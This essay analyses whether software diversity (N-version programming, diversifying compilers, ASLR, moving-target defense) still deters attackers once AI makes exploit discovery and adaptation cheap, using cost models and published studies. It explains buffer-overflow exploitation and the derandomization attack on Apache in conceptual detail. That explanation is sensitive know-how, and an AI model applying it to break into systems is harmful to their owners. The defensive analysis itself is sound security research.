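# Software diversity as a cost on attackers when AI makes finding exploits cheap

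## The claim that diversity makes attackers pay for each variant

Software diversity means running several versions of a program that do the same job but differ internally, so that one fault or attack does not affect them all. Engineers adopted it in the 1970s to keep embedded systems working despite programming errors. Since the 1990s, security researchers have also proposed it as a defense against deliberate attacks, usually arguing that an attacker who has to redo the work for every version will give up long before reaching every machine. That argument depends on how much the work costs, and it is in doubt because AI systems now find flaws and write working attacks for tens to thousands of dollars.

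### One flaw on a million machines

Suppose a million machines run the same mail program, and its programmer forgot to check the length of a sender's name before copying it into a fixed-size stretch of memory (a buffer). A long enough name overwrites whatever lies next to the buffer. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to make a program do something forbidden. The flaw does no harm by itself; the attacker still has to build an exploit, a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities. Here the exploit is a name of exactly the right length, ending in the address of instructions the attacker has chosen. Those last bytes replace the address the program will jump to next, so it runs the attacker's chosen instructions instead. To build the exploit, the attacker must know how far the replaced address lies from the start of the buffer and where the chosen instructions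 sit in memory.

If the million machines run identical copies of the software, they form a monoculture, and both numbers are the same on every machine. An attacker who works out the numbers on a single copy at home can then take over all million machines.

Now suppose the vendor ships a thousand variants, versions of a system that do the same job but differ in ways that matter to an attack, and gives each variant to a thousand machines. Every variant still contains the programmer's mistake, but the distances and addresses differ. The old exploit takes over the thousand machines running the variant it was built for, and probably crashes the program on the other 999,000. Carry-over, the share of variants on which one exploit works unchanged, has dropped from 100% to 0.1%. To take over the remaining machines, the attacker must measure the distances and addresses and rebuild the exploit 999 more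 times.

### Four ways to make programs differ

The oldest method is design diversity, in which separate programmers write each variant. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014), a survey of the field, traces it to N-version programming. In that method, N teams each write a full program from the same specification, preferably with different languages and tools. The N programs run side by side, and a vote among their outputs determines the result. Competing browsers, operating systems and databases also provide some unplanned design diversity. Because different people wrote each variant, a flaw in one may be absent from another, though separate teams sometimes make the same mistake.

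Artificial diversity takes much less work. A compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) or a loader (which places those instructions in memory) makes the variants automatically from the same source code. This is possible because source code specifies what a program must compute but leaves open many details of the translation, such as the order of some instructions or the gaps between stored items. A diversifying compiler chooses these details at random. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) describe one that scatters instructions with no effect through a program. This disrupts attacks that string together short fragments of the program's own code (gadgets), and by their count uniform diversification removes up to 99.95 percent of the original gadgets. The flaw in the source code remains in every variant, because the compiler translates the programmer's mistake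 along with everything else.

Address randomization (ASLR, or KASLR when it protects the kernel, the core of the operating system) places code and data at secret random memory locations each time a program or kernel starts. It also leaves the flaw in place. Larsen and colleagues call it a "poor man's diversity" because it moves each segment of memory by a constant amount. Everything inside a segment keeps its relative position, so an attacker who learns one address there can compute the others.

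The last form, moving-target defense, changes a running system's layout, addresses or platform over time. Larsen and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any defense that varies what an attacker faces in time or space, which would include the other forms too. Whether the flaw remains depends on what changes. A system that reshuffles its memory or network ports every minute still has the same flaw. Baudry and Monperrus report an experiment by Gorbenko and colleagues, who switched a cloud service among four operating systems with different open vulnerabilities over several weeks. An attacker can then use a flaw in one of the four only while that system is running.

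A mitigation is a protection that leaves a vulnerability in place but makes it harder to exploit. Artificial diversity, address randomization, and moving-target defenses that only reshuffle one program are all mitigations. They only lower the odds that an attack succeeds. *SoK* (2014), a review of automated diversity, notes that attacks on diversified software may succeed by chance, so the number of possible layouts has to be large.

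### From Cohen to a unique program for every computer

The security researcher Frederick Cohen gave an early form of the cost argument in 1993. According to University of Auckland lecture slides on his paper, *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution*, he thought attacks succeed in large part because attackers keep changing while defenses stay the same. He proposed using software to rewrite a program into equivalent versions, which always give the same outputs for the same inputs, by methods such as substituting instructions, reordering them and inserting garbage. An attack that worked on one version might then fail on another. The slides describe the ultimate defense as making attacks so complex that their cost is too high, but they caution that an evolved program may or may not be harder to attack. Two versions can give the same outputs whether or not they share the weaknesses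 an attack relies on, so equivalence doesn't determine how much of an old attack can be reused.

Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley observed in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997) that an attack script written on one machine would probably work on thousands of others. They argued that if attackers had to craft every intrusion for a particular machine, the cost of breaking in would rise "dramatically" and only sites with high-value information would be worth attacking. Those sites could protect themselves with stronger methods.

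In a small demonstration, they also changed the gcc compiler to add a random amount of padding, between 8 and 64 bytes in steps of 8, to any allocation of more than 16 bytes on the stack (the memory area that holds a function's working data and its return address). They then tried a published exploit that overflowed a buffer in lpr, the Linux printing command, in the way described above. The exploit failed because the padding had moved the return address. The padding hardly changed the running time of two test programs.

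The demonstration showed that an exploit built for the standard layout breaks on an altered one. Forrest and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the padding and adjusts for it, which might have taken little work, since each allocation had only eight possible amounts of padding. They did point out a related weakness, which is that the instructions the exploit was meant to run were also stored in a second, highly predictable place that the padding did not move.

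Forrest and colleagues made a second argument in the same paper, which has little to do with the effort of building attacks. They compared the random details of each machine to automatically generated "secrets", which legitimate code never needs and an attacker must obtain. They conceded that this does nothing against flaws "within the box", by which they meant attacks that work through the program's defined behavior and so do not depend on its layout. For example, if a program fails to ask for a password, every variant of it will have the same flaw.

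Monoculture became a political subject when Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues attacked Microsoft's dominance in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). The publisher was the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had already warned of software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. The report cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. It said the Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers".

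Histories of the cost argument include this report, but its own reasoning is mostly about shared loss. It distinguishes redundancy from diversification, since spare machines protect against random faults but not against an attack that can reach the spares too. It proposed that no operating system should exceed half of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. This would do little to raise an attacker's costs, since two systems with half the machines each require only two exploits instead of one, but it makes sense as a limit on how much a single worm can destroy. The claim met resistance at the time. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Geer's *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003) as part of a debate with Dave Aucsmith that included whether software monocultures existed at all. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer lost his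 job as chief technology officer of the consulting firm @Stake after the report came out, and felt vindicated when Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would build code-scrambling diversity into Windows Vista.

The argument that diversity multiplies the attacker's work went furthest in 2010, when Franz's *E unibus pluram* proposed giving every computer its own binary (the machine-code file that actually runs). An app store would contain a "multicompiler" that produced a new variant for each download. Franz estimated that this would cost the defender about nine cents per copy of the Firefox browser. He also explained the effect on the attacker's work more clearly than his predecessors had. Designing an exploit for a known vulnerability takes work, and in a monoculture the attacker spreads that work over millions of identical targets. With unique binaries, the attacker would need many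 different attacks and could not tell in advance which attack suited which target.

Franz also argued that diversity would make vulnerabilities harder to find. Attackers often find a flaw by comparing a program before and after a security update, because the differences lead them to what the vendor repaired. If every copy is unique and every update fits only one copy, an attacker may never have a matching pair to compare. He also wrote that vulnerabilities attackers find in their own copies would no longer carry over to other people's. That claim is too strong by his own distinction between vulnerabilities and exploits, because copies compiled from the same source share its vulnerabilities even though an exploit for one copy doesn't carry over to the others.

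Researchers still make the argument in much the same form. *Algorithmic Diversity for Software Security* (2013) opens by stating that diversification increases attackers' costs. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) describe varying a system as a long-standing way to raise the cost of attacks, on the grounds that an exploit tuned for one variant fails on the others.

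### The premises

Put in order, the cost argument has three premises:

1. An exploit built for one variant fails on the others.
2. Making the attack work on each new variant costs the attacker real effort.
3. That effort exceeds what the variant is worth to the attacker.

If all three conditions hold, a rational attacker exploits only the first variant. Machines running the other variants are still vulnerable, but attacking them would not be profitable.

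Premise 1 is a technical claim that an engineer can check by running an old exploit on a new variant. The lpr demonstration tested only this. Testing premise 2 requires an attacker who is free to adapt. Premise 3 compares the effort of attacking a variant with the value of what the attacker gains, so whether it holds depends on the target. Forrest and colleagues accepted from the start that it fails for high-value sites. It also depends on how finely the defender divides the population of machines. Under the 50 percent cap of Geer and colleagues, breaking one variant could give an attacker half the machines in a sector, which would justify almost any effort. Under Franz's proposal, it would give the attacker a single computer, so even a modest amount of extra work could put an attacker off.

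Cheap AI labor doesn't affect premise 1, because an exploit with the wrong address in it fails whether a person or a machine wrote it. It does challenge premises 2 and 3. The papers from Cohen to Franz assumed that a skilled person adapts the exploit, and skilled people are slow and scarce. Suppose, with invented figures, that a specialist needs a week per variant. The remaining 999 variants in the opening example would then take about nineteen years. If an AI agent needs an hour of computing for each, they take six weeks on one machine or an afternoon on three hundred, and premise 2 is much weaker. Premise 3 weakens too, since variants that were never worth a week of an expert's time may well be worth an hour of computing. Ciocarlie and colleagues give a reason to take this seriously: building an exploit is hard, but checking whether a candidate works is usually easy and unambiguous, so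 an agent can keep trying without supervision. They also expect AI agents to help defenders produce variants.

### Three costs under one name

Whether the challenge succeeds depends on what "cost" means, and the literature uses the word in three ways. Discovery cost covers finding a vulnerability and building the first exploit. Adaptation cost covers making an attack work on one more variant. Live cost covers learning which variant the real target runs, making failed attempts against it, and risking detection.

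The forms of diversity add to different parts of the attacker's work. Artificial diversity adds little to the work of finding flaws, because the variants share them, and relies on making the attacker adapt the exploit to each variant. Design diversity can make the attacker search for a flaw again, provided that the second program lacks the flaw found in the first. Address randomization mainly adds work during the attack itself. The machine chooses its memory layout at random at startup, so the attacker cannot look it up beforehand and has to guess it or make the running program leak it. Moving-target defense adds a time limit, because whatever the attacker has learned about the target goes out of date at the next change.

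The division matters because attackers can do some of the work in private. Offline search means looking for an attack on the attacker's own copy of the program, where failures use only computing time and AI makes the work easier. Discovery can happen offline whenever the attacker can obtain the program, but adaptation can happen offline only if the attacker can obtain the particular variant that the target runs. If a vendor's thousand variants are all available for download, an attacker can prepare an exploit for each one in advance. But when each machine has a unique binary or memory layout, the attacker has no copy to practice on and must do part of the adaptation on the target itself. Franz attached the same condition to his proposal, writing that attacks on a chosen target become harder only "as long as the attacker has no way of determining which specific binary" it runs.

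## Cost models of when extra variants deter an attacker

Discovery, adaptation and live costs add up to one bill, and a short formula shows how that bill grows with the number of variants. Suppose an attacker wants every machine in a population that runs n variants. Let D stand for the discovery cost, a for the cost of adapting the exploit to one more variant, s for the carry-over, and m for the live cost of attacking one variant. The total is roughly

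C = D + (1 − s)na + nm

The attacker incurs D once. One exploit works unchanged on a share s of the n variants, including the one it was built for, so the other (1 − s)n variants each need an adaptation costing a. Every variant also has a live cost m, because the attacker has to reach real machines whether or not the exploit needed changes. In a monoculture, n and s are both 1, so the adaptation term is zero and the total cost is D + m. In the mail-program example, n is 1,000 and s is 0.1%, so the attacker adapts the exploit 999 times.

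The formula assumes every adaptation has the same cost, although an attacker probably gets better with practice. It also counts live cost per variant, although an attacker may have to work out separately which variant each machine runs. In that case, m is larger for variants that run on many machines.

### What remains when search becomes cheap

Suppose AI divides both D and a by k and leaves m unchanged. The total cost becomes D/k + (1 − s)na/k + nm. As k grows, the first two terms shrink toward zero and the total approaches the live cost, nm. The table uses invented figures: 1,000 variants, a discovery cost of $100,000, an adaptation cost of $20,000 and a live cost of $5 per variant.

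| k | Discovery | 999 adaptations | Live cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $19,980,000 | $5,000 | $20,085,000 |
| 400 | $250 | $49,950 | $5,000 | $55,200 |
| 4,000 | $25 | $4,995 | $5,000 | $10,020 |
| 40,000 | $2.50 | $499.50 | $5,000 | $5,502 |

Live cost rises from a negligible share of the total to about nine-tenths of it. Keeping m constant favors the defender, since an AI agent can presumably do some of the probing more cheaply too. Changing the system often does not guarantee a high m either. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight argue that moving-target defenses often add limited security against sophisticated attackers.

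### When the bill exceeds the prize

Whether $55,200 is a lot depends on what the machines are worth. An attacker who already has a working exploit, and who cares only about money, will adapt it to another variant if the machines running that variant are worth more than a + m. Let N be the number of machines and w the value of each one to the attacker. If the machines are split evenly, a variant is worth Nw/n, and diversity deters the attacker when

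Nw/n < a + m, or equivalently n > Nw/(a + m)

If each of the million machines is worth $10 to the attacker, each of 1,000 equal variants is worth $10,000. Ignoring live cost for now, if an adaptation costs $20,000, the attacker would lose $10,000 on each one and so stops after the first variant. With the discovery cost in the table, the attacker would not start at all, because $100,000 of work would yield a single variant worth $10,000, compared with $10 million in a monoculture. So when adaptation is expensive, diversity can protect the first group of machines as well as the rest.

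If an adaptation costs $50, the attacker makes $9,950 on each variant and attacks them all. To restore deterrence, the defender must divide the population into more than 200,000 variants, so that each holds fewer than 5 machines. The break-even point was 500 variants when an adaptation cost $20,000, so cutting that cost by a factor of 400 raises the number of variants needed by the same factor.

The defender can add variants only until every computer has a unique binary, as Franz proposes. At that point n is a million and a variant is worth $10. An adaptation cost of $50 would still deter the attacker, but a cost of $5 would not, and the defender could not divide the machines any further. Only live cost can deter an attacker whose adaptations cost less than $10. If an adaptation costs $50 and the attacker must also spend $950 at the target for each variant, the attacker is deterred once variants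 hold fewer than 100 machines each, which takes just over 10,000 variants.

At the other end, two or three variants do almost nothing to deter an attacker. With two, each is worth $5 million to the attacker, far more than any plausible adaptation cost. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), a Schneier on Security blog post, likewise concluded that "two is little better than one" in monoculture terms, comparing software with potatoes, whose diversity in South America comes from hundreds of varieties.

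These results are sensitive to the assumed $10. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, cited a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 per thousand compromised machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. At those prices, a variant with 1,000 machines is worth $100 to $180. Adapting to it for $50 is still profitable, but the defender needs only 2,000 to 3,600 variants to make it unprofitable. If each adaptation cost $200, the original 1,000 variants would deter the attacker. Diversity is therefore more likely to protect home computers that sell for cents than machines that hold something valuable.

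This mechanism does not protect a single target worth $1 million. The attacker needs an exploit only for the variant the target runs, so the other 999 variants do not raise the cost. Even at the old price of $20,000, adapting the exploit costs a fiftieth of what the target is worth. The exception is an attacker who cannot find out which variant the target runs and so prepares an exploit for every one. That would cost about $20 million at the old price, far more than the target is worth, but only about $50,000 at the new one. The attacker would also incur the live cost of trying the exploits on the target.

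### A larger bill is not always a deterrent

The claim that diversity raises an attacker's costs can mean either that the attacker pays more than in a monoculture or that the attacker pays more than the machines are worth.

The first claim still holds when search is cheap. Excluding live cost, the table's cost for 1,000 variants is about $20.1 million, against $100,000 for a monoculture, so diversity multiplies the attacker's cost by about 201. If AI makes both discovery and adaptation 400 times cheaper, the costs fall to $50,200 and $250, but the ratio is still about 201 because D and a have fallen by the same factor. The multiplier would shrink only if adaptation costs fell by a larger factor than discovery costs.

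The claim that extra variants deter an attacker fails when adapting an exploit is cheap, because the attacker's costs fall but the value of a successful attack does not. If each adaptation costs little, attacking two hundred variants can still cost little in total. Writers who argue that diversity "raises the cost of attacks" usually show that costs rise and leave the reader to infer that attackers will be deterred. Once adaptation is cheap, deterrence needs its own argument, one that compares the total cost with what the attacker stands to gain.

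### Attackers with limited computing capacity

The multiplier still matters to an attacker who cannot buy enough computing. Suppose the $50 adaptation consists of 25 hours on a machine that rents for $2 an hour. The 999 adaptations then take 24,975 machine-hours, which is about a day for an attacker with 1,000 machines and 104 days for an attacker with 10. If the vendor repairs the flaw on every computer after 30 days, the attacker with 10 machines will have completed 288 adaptations. Together with the first variant, these give the attacker 289,000 computers, whereas in a monoculture the attacker would have had all million on the first day.

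Limited capacity also adds an opportunity cost to each adaptation, since a machine working on one variant can't be used for anything else. In the example, each adaptation earns $10,000 in 25 hours, or $400 an hour before costs. If the attacker could earn $500 an hour by using the same machines to attack another product, they would do that first. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) lists better alternatives for the attacker among the reasons why feasible attacks never happen.

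Neither effect strictly deters the attacker, because every variant remains worth attacking. The defender does gain time, but how much depends on the attacker's computing power and how fast the defender installs patches. An attacker who is well funded or uses stolen computing capacity may hardly notice the delay.

### Models of which attacks pay

Herley and Florêncio, then at Microsoft Research, developed the profit side of this calculation in several papers to explain why most internet users escape harm even though most have poor security. Herley's answer starts from the condition that an attacker's average gain must exceed the average cost, counting failed attacks as well as successful ones. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money.

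Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost, as with spam or worms. The cost of a non-scalable attack is proportional to the number of targets. Diversity can be understood as an attempt to turn a scalable attack into a non-scalable one, by making the attacker pay *a* for every variant instead of *D* once. AI lowers the cost of each adaptation but does not undo that change, because 1,000 adaptations still cost 1,000 times as much as one.

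How low the amount must go depends on the target. An earlier paper, Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), concluded that attacks needing effort for each user will reach only a tiny fraction of users. Lecture slides on the paper, *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), analyze a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign broke even, an attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each victim could have reached only 386 people for the same money. Tailoring the messages might have raised the response about 4.5-fold, but it would have paid only if it added less than $0.00002 per message.

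At that margin, an AI system that tailored each email for one cent would still be 500 times too expensive for this campaign. The ratio of prize to cost is much better for an attacker who adapts an exploit to a software variant, since one adaptation works on every machine running that variant. In the worked example, a $50 adaptation spread over 1,000 machines costs 5 cents per machine, against a prize of $10.

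Herley also considered attacks that cost nothing. The profit condition would then restrain no one, and a defender could not neglect any weakness. But he argued that costs never fall that low. Setup and infrastructure cost money, and so does cashing out. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules" to pass the money on in a form that banks cannot reverse, and each mule can be used only once or twice. If a falls, cashing out still costs the same. That expense protects a monoculture as much as a diverse population, so it is a reason to use a low value for w, but not a benefit of diversity.

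Florêncio and Herley wrote the attacker's expected profit from a mass attack as

(1 − f) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N)

Here pᵢ is the chance that user i succumbs, Gᵢ is what the attacker gains from that user, f is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud, and C(N) is the cost of attacking N users. The attacker's gain is the total across everyone attacked, so a few easy victims do not make an attack profitable if they are rare and hard to identify. Suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and that an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens about one account in a million.

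From this they concluded that diversity matters more than strength. All users can be careless as long as they are careless in different ways, because then no single form of carelessness is common enough to be worth exploiting. They were writing about passwords but cited Geer and colleagues on software, where the same reasoning applies. A flawed program is fairly safe if few machines run it.

That safety depends on C(N) staying high relative to the gain. Florêncio and Herley wrote that learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the names are worth, but that reflected the cost of research at the time. If an AI agent can do the research, or adapt an exploit to a rare variant, at very little cost, rare weaknesses become worth exploiting and the people who relied on their rarity lose their protection. Cheaper research does not change the factor f, so fraud detection keeps its value.

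In their model, competition also reduces each attacker's profit. When an attack succeeds reliably, every attacker who tries it gets into the same accounts, and they must divide the proceeds. Cheap adaptation should draw in more attackers and so shrink each one's share. In the worked example, a variant that yields $10,000 and costs each attacker $50 to adapt to stops being profitable once 200 attackers share it. This limits the number of attackers but doesn't help the victims, whose machines are compromised either way.

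Florêncio and Herley's model leaves out attackers who want something other than money, attackers who know their victim, and long campaigns against specific organizations, so it doesn't cover the million-dollar target.

### Entropy and the choice of software

The worked example assumed variants of equal size, which real populations rarely have. Neti, Somayaji and Locasto (2012), in *Software diversity*, proposed a way to measure diversity when some products are much more common than others. They drew a graph with computers on one side and vulnerabilities on the other, and a line from each computer to every vulnerability it has. If pᵢ is the share of all lines that lead to vulnerability i, the diversity number of order q is

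N_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

At q = 0, this measure counts the vulnerabilities. As q approaches 1, it becomes the exponential of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of how evenly something is spread. At higher values of q, the most common vulnerabilities dominate the result. The result can be interpreted as the number of equally common vulnerabilities that would give the same diversity.

Neti and colleagues applied the measure to desktop computers in 2011, assuming that each had one operating system and one browser. The three operating systems had 91%, 6% and 3% of the market, and the three browsers had 56%, 23% and 21%. If each product counts as one vulnerability, the formula gives 6 at order 0, about 3.9 at order 1 and about 3.2 at order 2. So the six products provided roughly as much diversity as three or four equally popular ones. The n in the cost formula needs the same correction,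 because if 91% of machines run one variant, an attacker can get most of the prize with a single exploit, even if the population has a thousand variants.

Neti and colleagues also asked whether computer owners would choose to diversify. In their simplest game, two owners share a vulnerability that attackers have just used, and each decides whether to stay or switch to other software. Switching costs c_w. Sharing a vulnerability costs c₂ on top of the ordinary cost of having one, because shared flaws attract further attacks. If switching costs less than sharing, the best outcome is for one owner to switch and the other to stay. But if they cannot coordinate and both choose at random, each stays with probability (c₂ + c_w)/2c₂ in equilibrium. When switching costs half as much as sharing, that probability is 75%, and the two owners end up with the same software in 62.5% of cases. They concluded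 that a supply of alternatives is not enough and that some coordination would help.

For larger populations, Neti and colleagues modeled each owner's cost as a function that rises with the number of users of a product and combines the added risk of being a common target with the benefits of compatibility. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, had called the added risk the "monoculture penalty" and attributed it to attackers preferring common products and infections spreading faster among them. The model predicts that the alternatives will attract equal numbers of users, while the original product keeps more because switching has a cost. Neti and colleagues did not know the function's shape, so they proposed a modified hacking competition to collect data on it.

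Their model has no variable for the attacker's costs. It assumes that all computers are equally valuable and have the same number of vulnerabilities, and that all vulnerabilities are equally hard to find and equally damaging. The diversity number therefore measures how much an attacker gains from one exploit. It stays the same whether the next exploit costs $20,000 or $50, so it cannot be used to predict how many exploits an attacker will pay for.

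In the game, a fall in a does weaken the incentive to diversify. If attackers can attack rare products as well as common ones, owners of rare products lose much of their advantage, and c₂, the extra cost of sharing, goes down. Once c₂ falls below c_w, both owners keep the software they have. In the larger game, the compatibility benefits of a popular product could outweigh its extra risk, so the combined cost would no longer rise with popularity, contrary to what Neti and colleagues assumed. Cheap exploits would then push owners toward the same software, even though diversity would still limit the damage from any single exploit.

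### One configuration with automatic variants

The attacker considered so far wants to compromise the whole population. An attacker who needs only one machine, for instance to get inside an organization's network, can target the weakest variant, so more variants may give that attacker more opportunities. Birman and Schneider (2009) took this problem seriously in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*. They argued that fears about monocultures oversimplify, and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is "a very sensible defense."

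Schneider and Birman's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008) gives the reasoning in more detail. It reports on a 2007 workshop that the US Air Force requested when it planned to run nearly identical software on all new desktop computers. The report divides attacks by the source of the weakness. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes administrators or users make when setting up a machine. Technology attacks exploit programming and design errors, the vulnerabilities discussed so far. Trust attacks exploit unjustified assumptions about which machines or users are trustworthy.

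Birman and Schneider believed that configuration mistakes were the easiest to exploit and probably the most common route for attackers, though they had no data and suggested that the National Security Agency check. A monoculture helps prevent these mistakes because experts can prepare one configuration carefully and use it everywhere. In a highly varied fleet, somebody will almost certainly make a mistake. In a hypothetical fleet of 500 separately configured machines, each with a 1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one such error is over 99%.

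The report then argues that attackers who could no longer use configuration attacks would turn to programming errors, where a monoculture is weakest. Artificial diversity is meant to counter those attacks without changing the configuration. Trust attacks would still need other defenses. The report also warns that artificial diversity often turns a break-in into a crash, which is a poor trade-off for a military system that has to stay available.

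Birman and Schneider's argument concerns the order in which attackers choose their methods, and it includes no equations or measured costs. Its premise that attackers take the cheapest route still holds if the adaptation cost a falls. The defense they recommend is affected more, because once a is close to zero, only live cost is left to deter attackers. The order of attack may also change. If programming errors became cheaper to exploit than configuration mistakes, attackers would start with those errors, and a locked-down configuration would divert fewer attacks than Birman and Schneider expected.

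### The values that the models lack

None of these models supplies a value for a, s or m, although those values decide the outcome.

It is doubtful that a, the attacker's cost for each further variant, is even constant. In *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience*, Coffman and Gearhart (2019) expect it to stay level at first, then fall as the attacker notices what the variants have in common, until more diversity adds nothing to the attacker's cost. They did not fit this curve to data. If it is right, the cost argument was weaker than it looked even at the price of human labor. Suppose an attacker learns enough from 20 adaptations at $20,000 each to automate the rest. The attacker loses $200,000 on those 20, but the remaining 979 variants are worth almost $9.8 million. An attacker who looked only one variant ahead would give up, while one who planned further would accept the early losses.

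Coffman and Gearhart did measure something related to s. They compiled 100 variants of each program in a standard set of Linux utilities and counted the gadgets that did the same thing at the same address in several variants. When they only shuffled the order of functions, 26% of gadgets survived across a pair of variants and about 8% across larger groups. With the other methods they tested, less than 5% survived across the larger groups.

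These percentages are survival rates for individual gadgets, not whole exploits. An exploit that needs 10 particular gadgets carries over to a second variant only if all 10 survive. That would happen about once in 700,000 tries if each gadget had an independent 26% chance of surviving, but survival isn't independent, because the surviving gadgets cluster near the start of the program. An attacker with several variants to compare can also build the exploit from survivors alone. Coffman and Gearhart note that common attacks need only about 10 to 20 gadgets. In a program with 1,000 gadgets, a 3% survival rate leaves 30, which might be enough for an exploit that works on every variant in the group. So s depends on how carefully the attacker chooses gadgets as well as on the compiler.

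The live cost m depends on facts about the defender that none of the models include, such as whether anyone investigates a crash and whether the attacker can tell from outside which variant is running. Herley's analysis of how attackers find profitable victims shows how hard it can be to identify the right targets. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker needs a visible feature that is 500 times more common among good targets than among the rest. An attacker who needs the same success rate with an exploit for one of 1,000 equal variants needs a sign that is about 50 times more common on machines running that variant. A version number in a server's greeting might be such a sign, but a random memory layout normally can't be seen from outside.

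Researchers have looked for a general measure that would avoid estimating these values one by one. Schneider reported in 2008 that no diversity metric could predict resistance to particular classes of attack. In her 2024 doctoral thesis, *Knowledge Reuse as a Foundation for Security Metrics*, Mansourzadeh still found little basis for deciding how much diversity a system needs, or what kind. She proposes measuring how much of what attackers learn from one attack they can reuse in the next, which is close to measuring s and how quickly a falls with practice. She acknowledges that her metrics cannot always be calculated for real systems and recommends them partly as a guide to thinking.

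## Costs an attacker must pay at the live target

The cost formula is based on the assumption that making exploits easier to find does not change the live cost m. That assumption is most plausible for address randomization, because the attacker's copy of the program has the same flaws as the victim's but a different random memory layout. The attacker has to test each guess at the layout on the victim, where a wrong guess usually crashes the program and may alert someone.

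### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose there are N equally likely layouts and the exploit works on only one of them. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can rule out each layout that fails. The right one is equally likely to be found on any guess from the first to the Nth, so the average number of guesses is (1 + 2 + … + N)/N, or (N + 1)/2. If the defender draws a new layout after each attempt, every guess succeeds with probability 1/N regardless of earlier failures, so the average is N.

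*On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) analyzes a layout with 16 random bits, which allows 65,536 possible layouts. The attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average if the layout is fixed and 65,536 if it changes after every attempt, so changing it adds no more protection than one extra random bit. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) also concludes that re-randomizing at most doubles the time that pure guessing takes. An attack that took minutes would still take minutes, and the doubling is unnecessary when there are already too many possible layouts for guessing to work.

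Re-randomizing adds even less against an attacker who must stop early. With 65,536 possible layouts, an attacker who gets only 100 guesses has about a 0.15% chance of success whether or not the layout changes between guesses. How long the defender lets the guessing go on matters much more. Suppose that after each failed guess the defender has a probability d of noticing and shutting the attacker out for good. If the layout changes every time, the attacker's chance of getting in first is about 1/(1 + Nd), where N is the number of layouts. With the same 65,536 layouts, that chance is about 0.15% if the defender reacts to one failure in 100, and about 60% if the defender reacts to only one in 100,000.

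These figures are for a single victim. An attacker who would accept any of the million machines in the mail-program example can send one guess to each, and about 15 guesses will succeed on average. Randomization still protects nearly all the machines, but each crashes at most once, so the owner of any one machine doesn't see the repeated crashes that would reveal the attack.

### An attack that took 216 seconds

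Shacham and colleagues tried the guessing attack on the Apache web server, running on 32-bit Linux with PaX, a set of security patches that put the shared libraries at one of 65,536 positions. They added a buffer overflow to Apache, modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle module. Because PaX also blocked injected code, the exploit had to jump to a function already in a library, which required knowing the library's position.

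Apache handles requests in child processes that inherit their parent's memory layout, and it replaces any child that crashes. A wrong guess at a library function's position therefore crashed only one child, and the attacker could guess again against a replacement with the same layout. The connection hung for 16 seconds when a guess was right, and the attacker could then calculate the position of every other function in the library. In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216.

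The attack made roughly 150 guesses a second. This rate depended on Apache's default limit of 150 simultaneous child processes, so a server with a lower limit would have taken longer to break into. A defender can also slow the guessing. Grsecurity, a set of Linux security patches, reportedly did this by making a program wait about 30 seconds after a crash before it could start new processes. At one guess every 30 seconds, 32,768 guesses take about 11 days.

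Shacham and colleagues doubted that crash monitors would work well in practice. If a monitor reacts to ten crashes in a minute, an attacker can cause nine a minute and still finish in about two and a half days. Blocking the source of the guesses fails against an attacker who controls many thousands of hijacked computers and uses each one once. If the monitor shuts the server down, anyone can take it offline by crashing it. They cited reports from 2000 that an hour of downtime cost Amazon about $180,000. An administrator who gets an alert has less than four minutes to work out whether the crashes are an attack or a harmless bug, and even experts get this wrong. Apache's developers once announced that a flaw could do no more than crash the server on 32-bit systems, then retracted this when somebody published a working exploit.

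These objections are about defenders in 2004, who had to choose between a slow human and a simple automatic rule. They matter here because d, the chance that a failure has consequences, depends on the defender's judgment, which AI may also improve.

The other remedy is a larger N. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 random bits, which would take more than a century to search at their guessing rate, but real systems have had fewer. Libraries on 64-bit Linux had 28 until 2022, when a kernel change began placing large files only at multiples of two megabytes, which cut the number to 19. At 150 guesses a second against a fixed layout, 28 bits take about ten days to guess on average, and 19 bits take half an hour. Ubuntu responded to the reduction by raising its randomization setting.

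A compiler can add another 10 to 12 bits of randomness by shuffling the functions inside a library, which makes guessing take about 1,000 to 4,000 times as long. But the order stays the same until someone recompiles the library, and any user of the machine can look it up.

### Exploits that need fewer guesses

N in these calculations is the number of possibilities that a particular exploit has to distinguish, and the attacker has some control over it. A conventional version of the attack on Apache required the attacker to know the positions of both the stack and the library. Guessing both at once would have meant searching 40 bits, and guessing one after the other about 25. Shacham and colleagues noticed that the program had left a usable address on the stack. By building the exploit around that address, they cut the search to 16 bits, which is about 17 million times smaller than a 40-bit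 search. They could work all of this out on their own machines.

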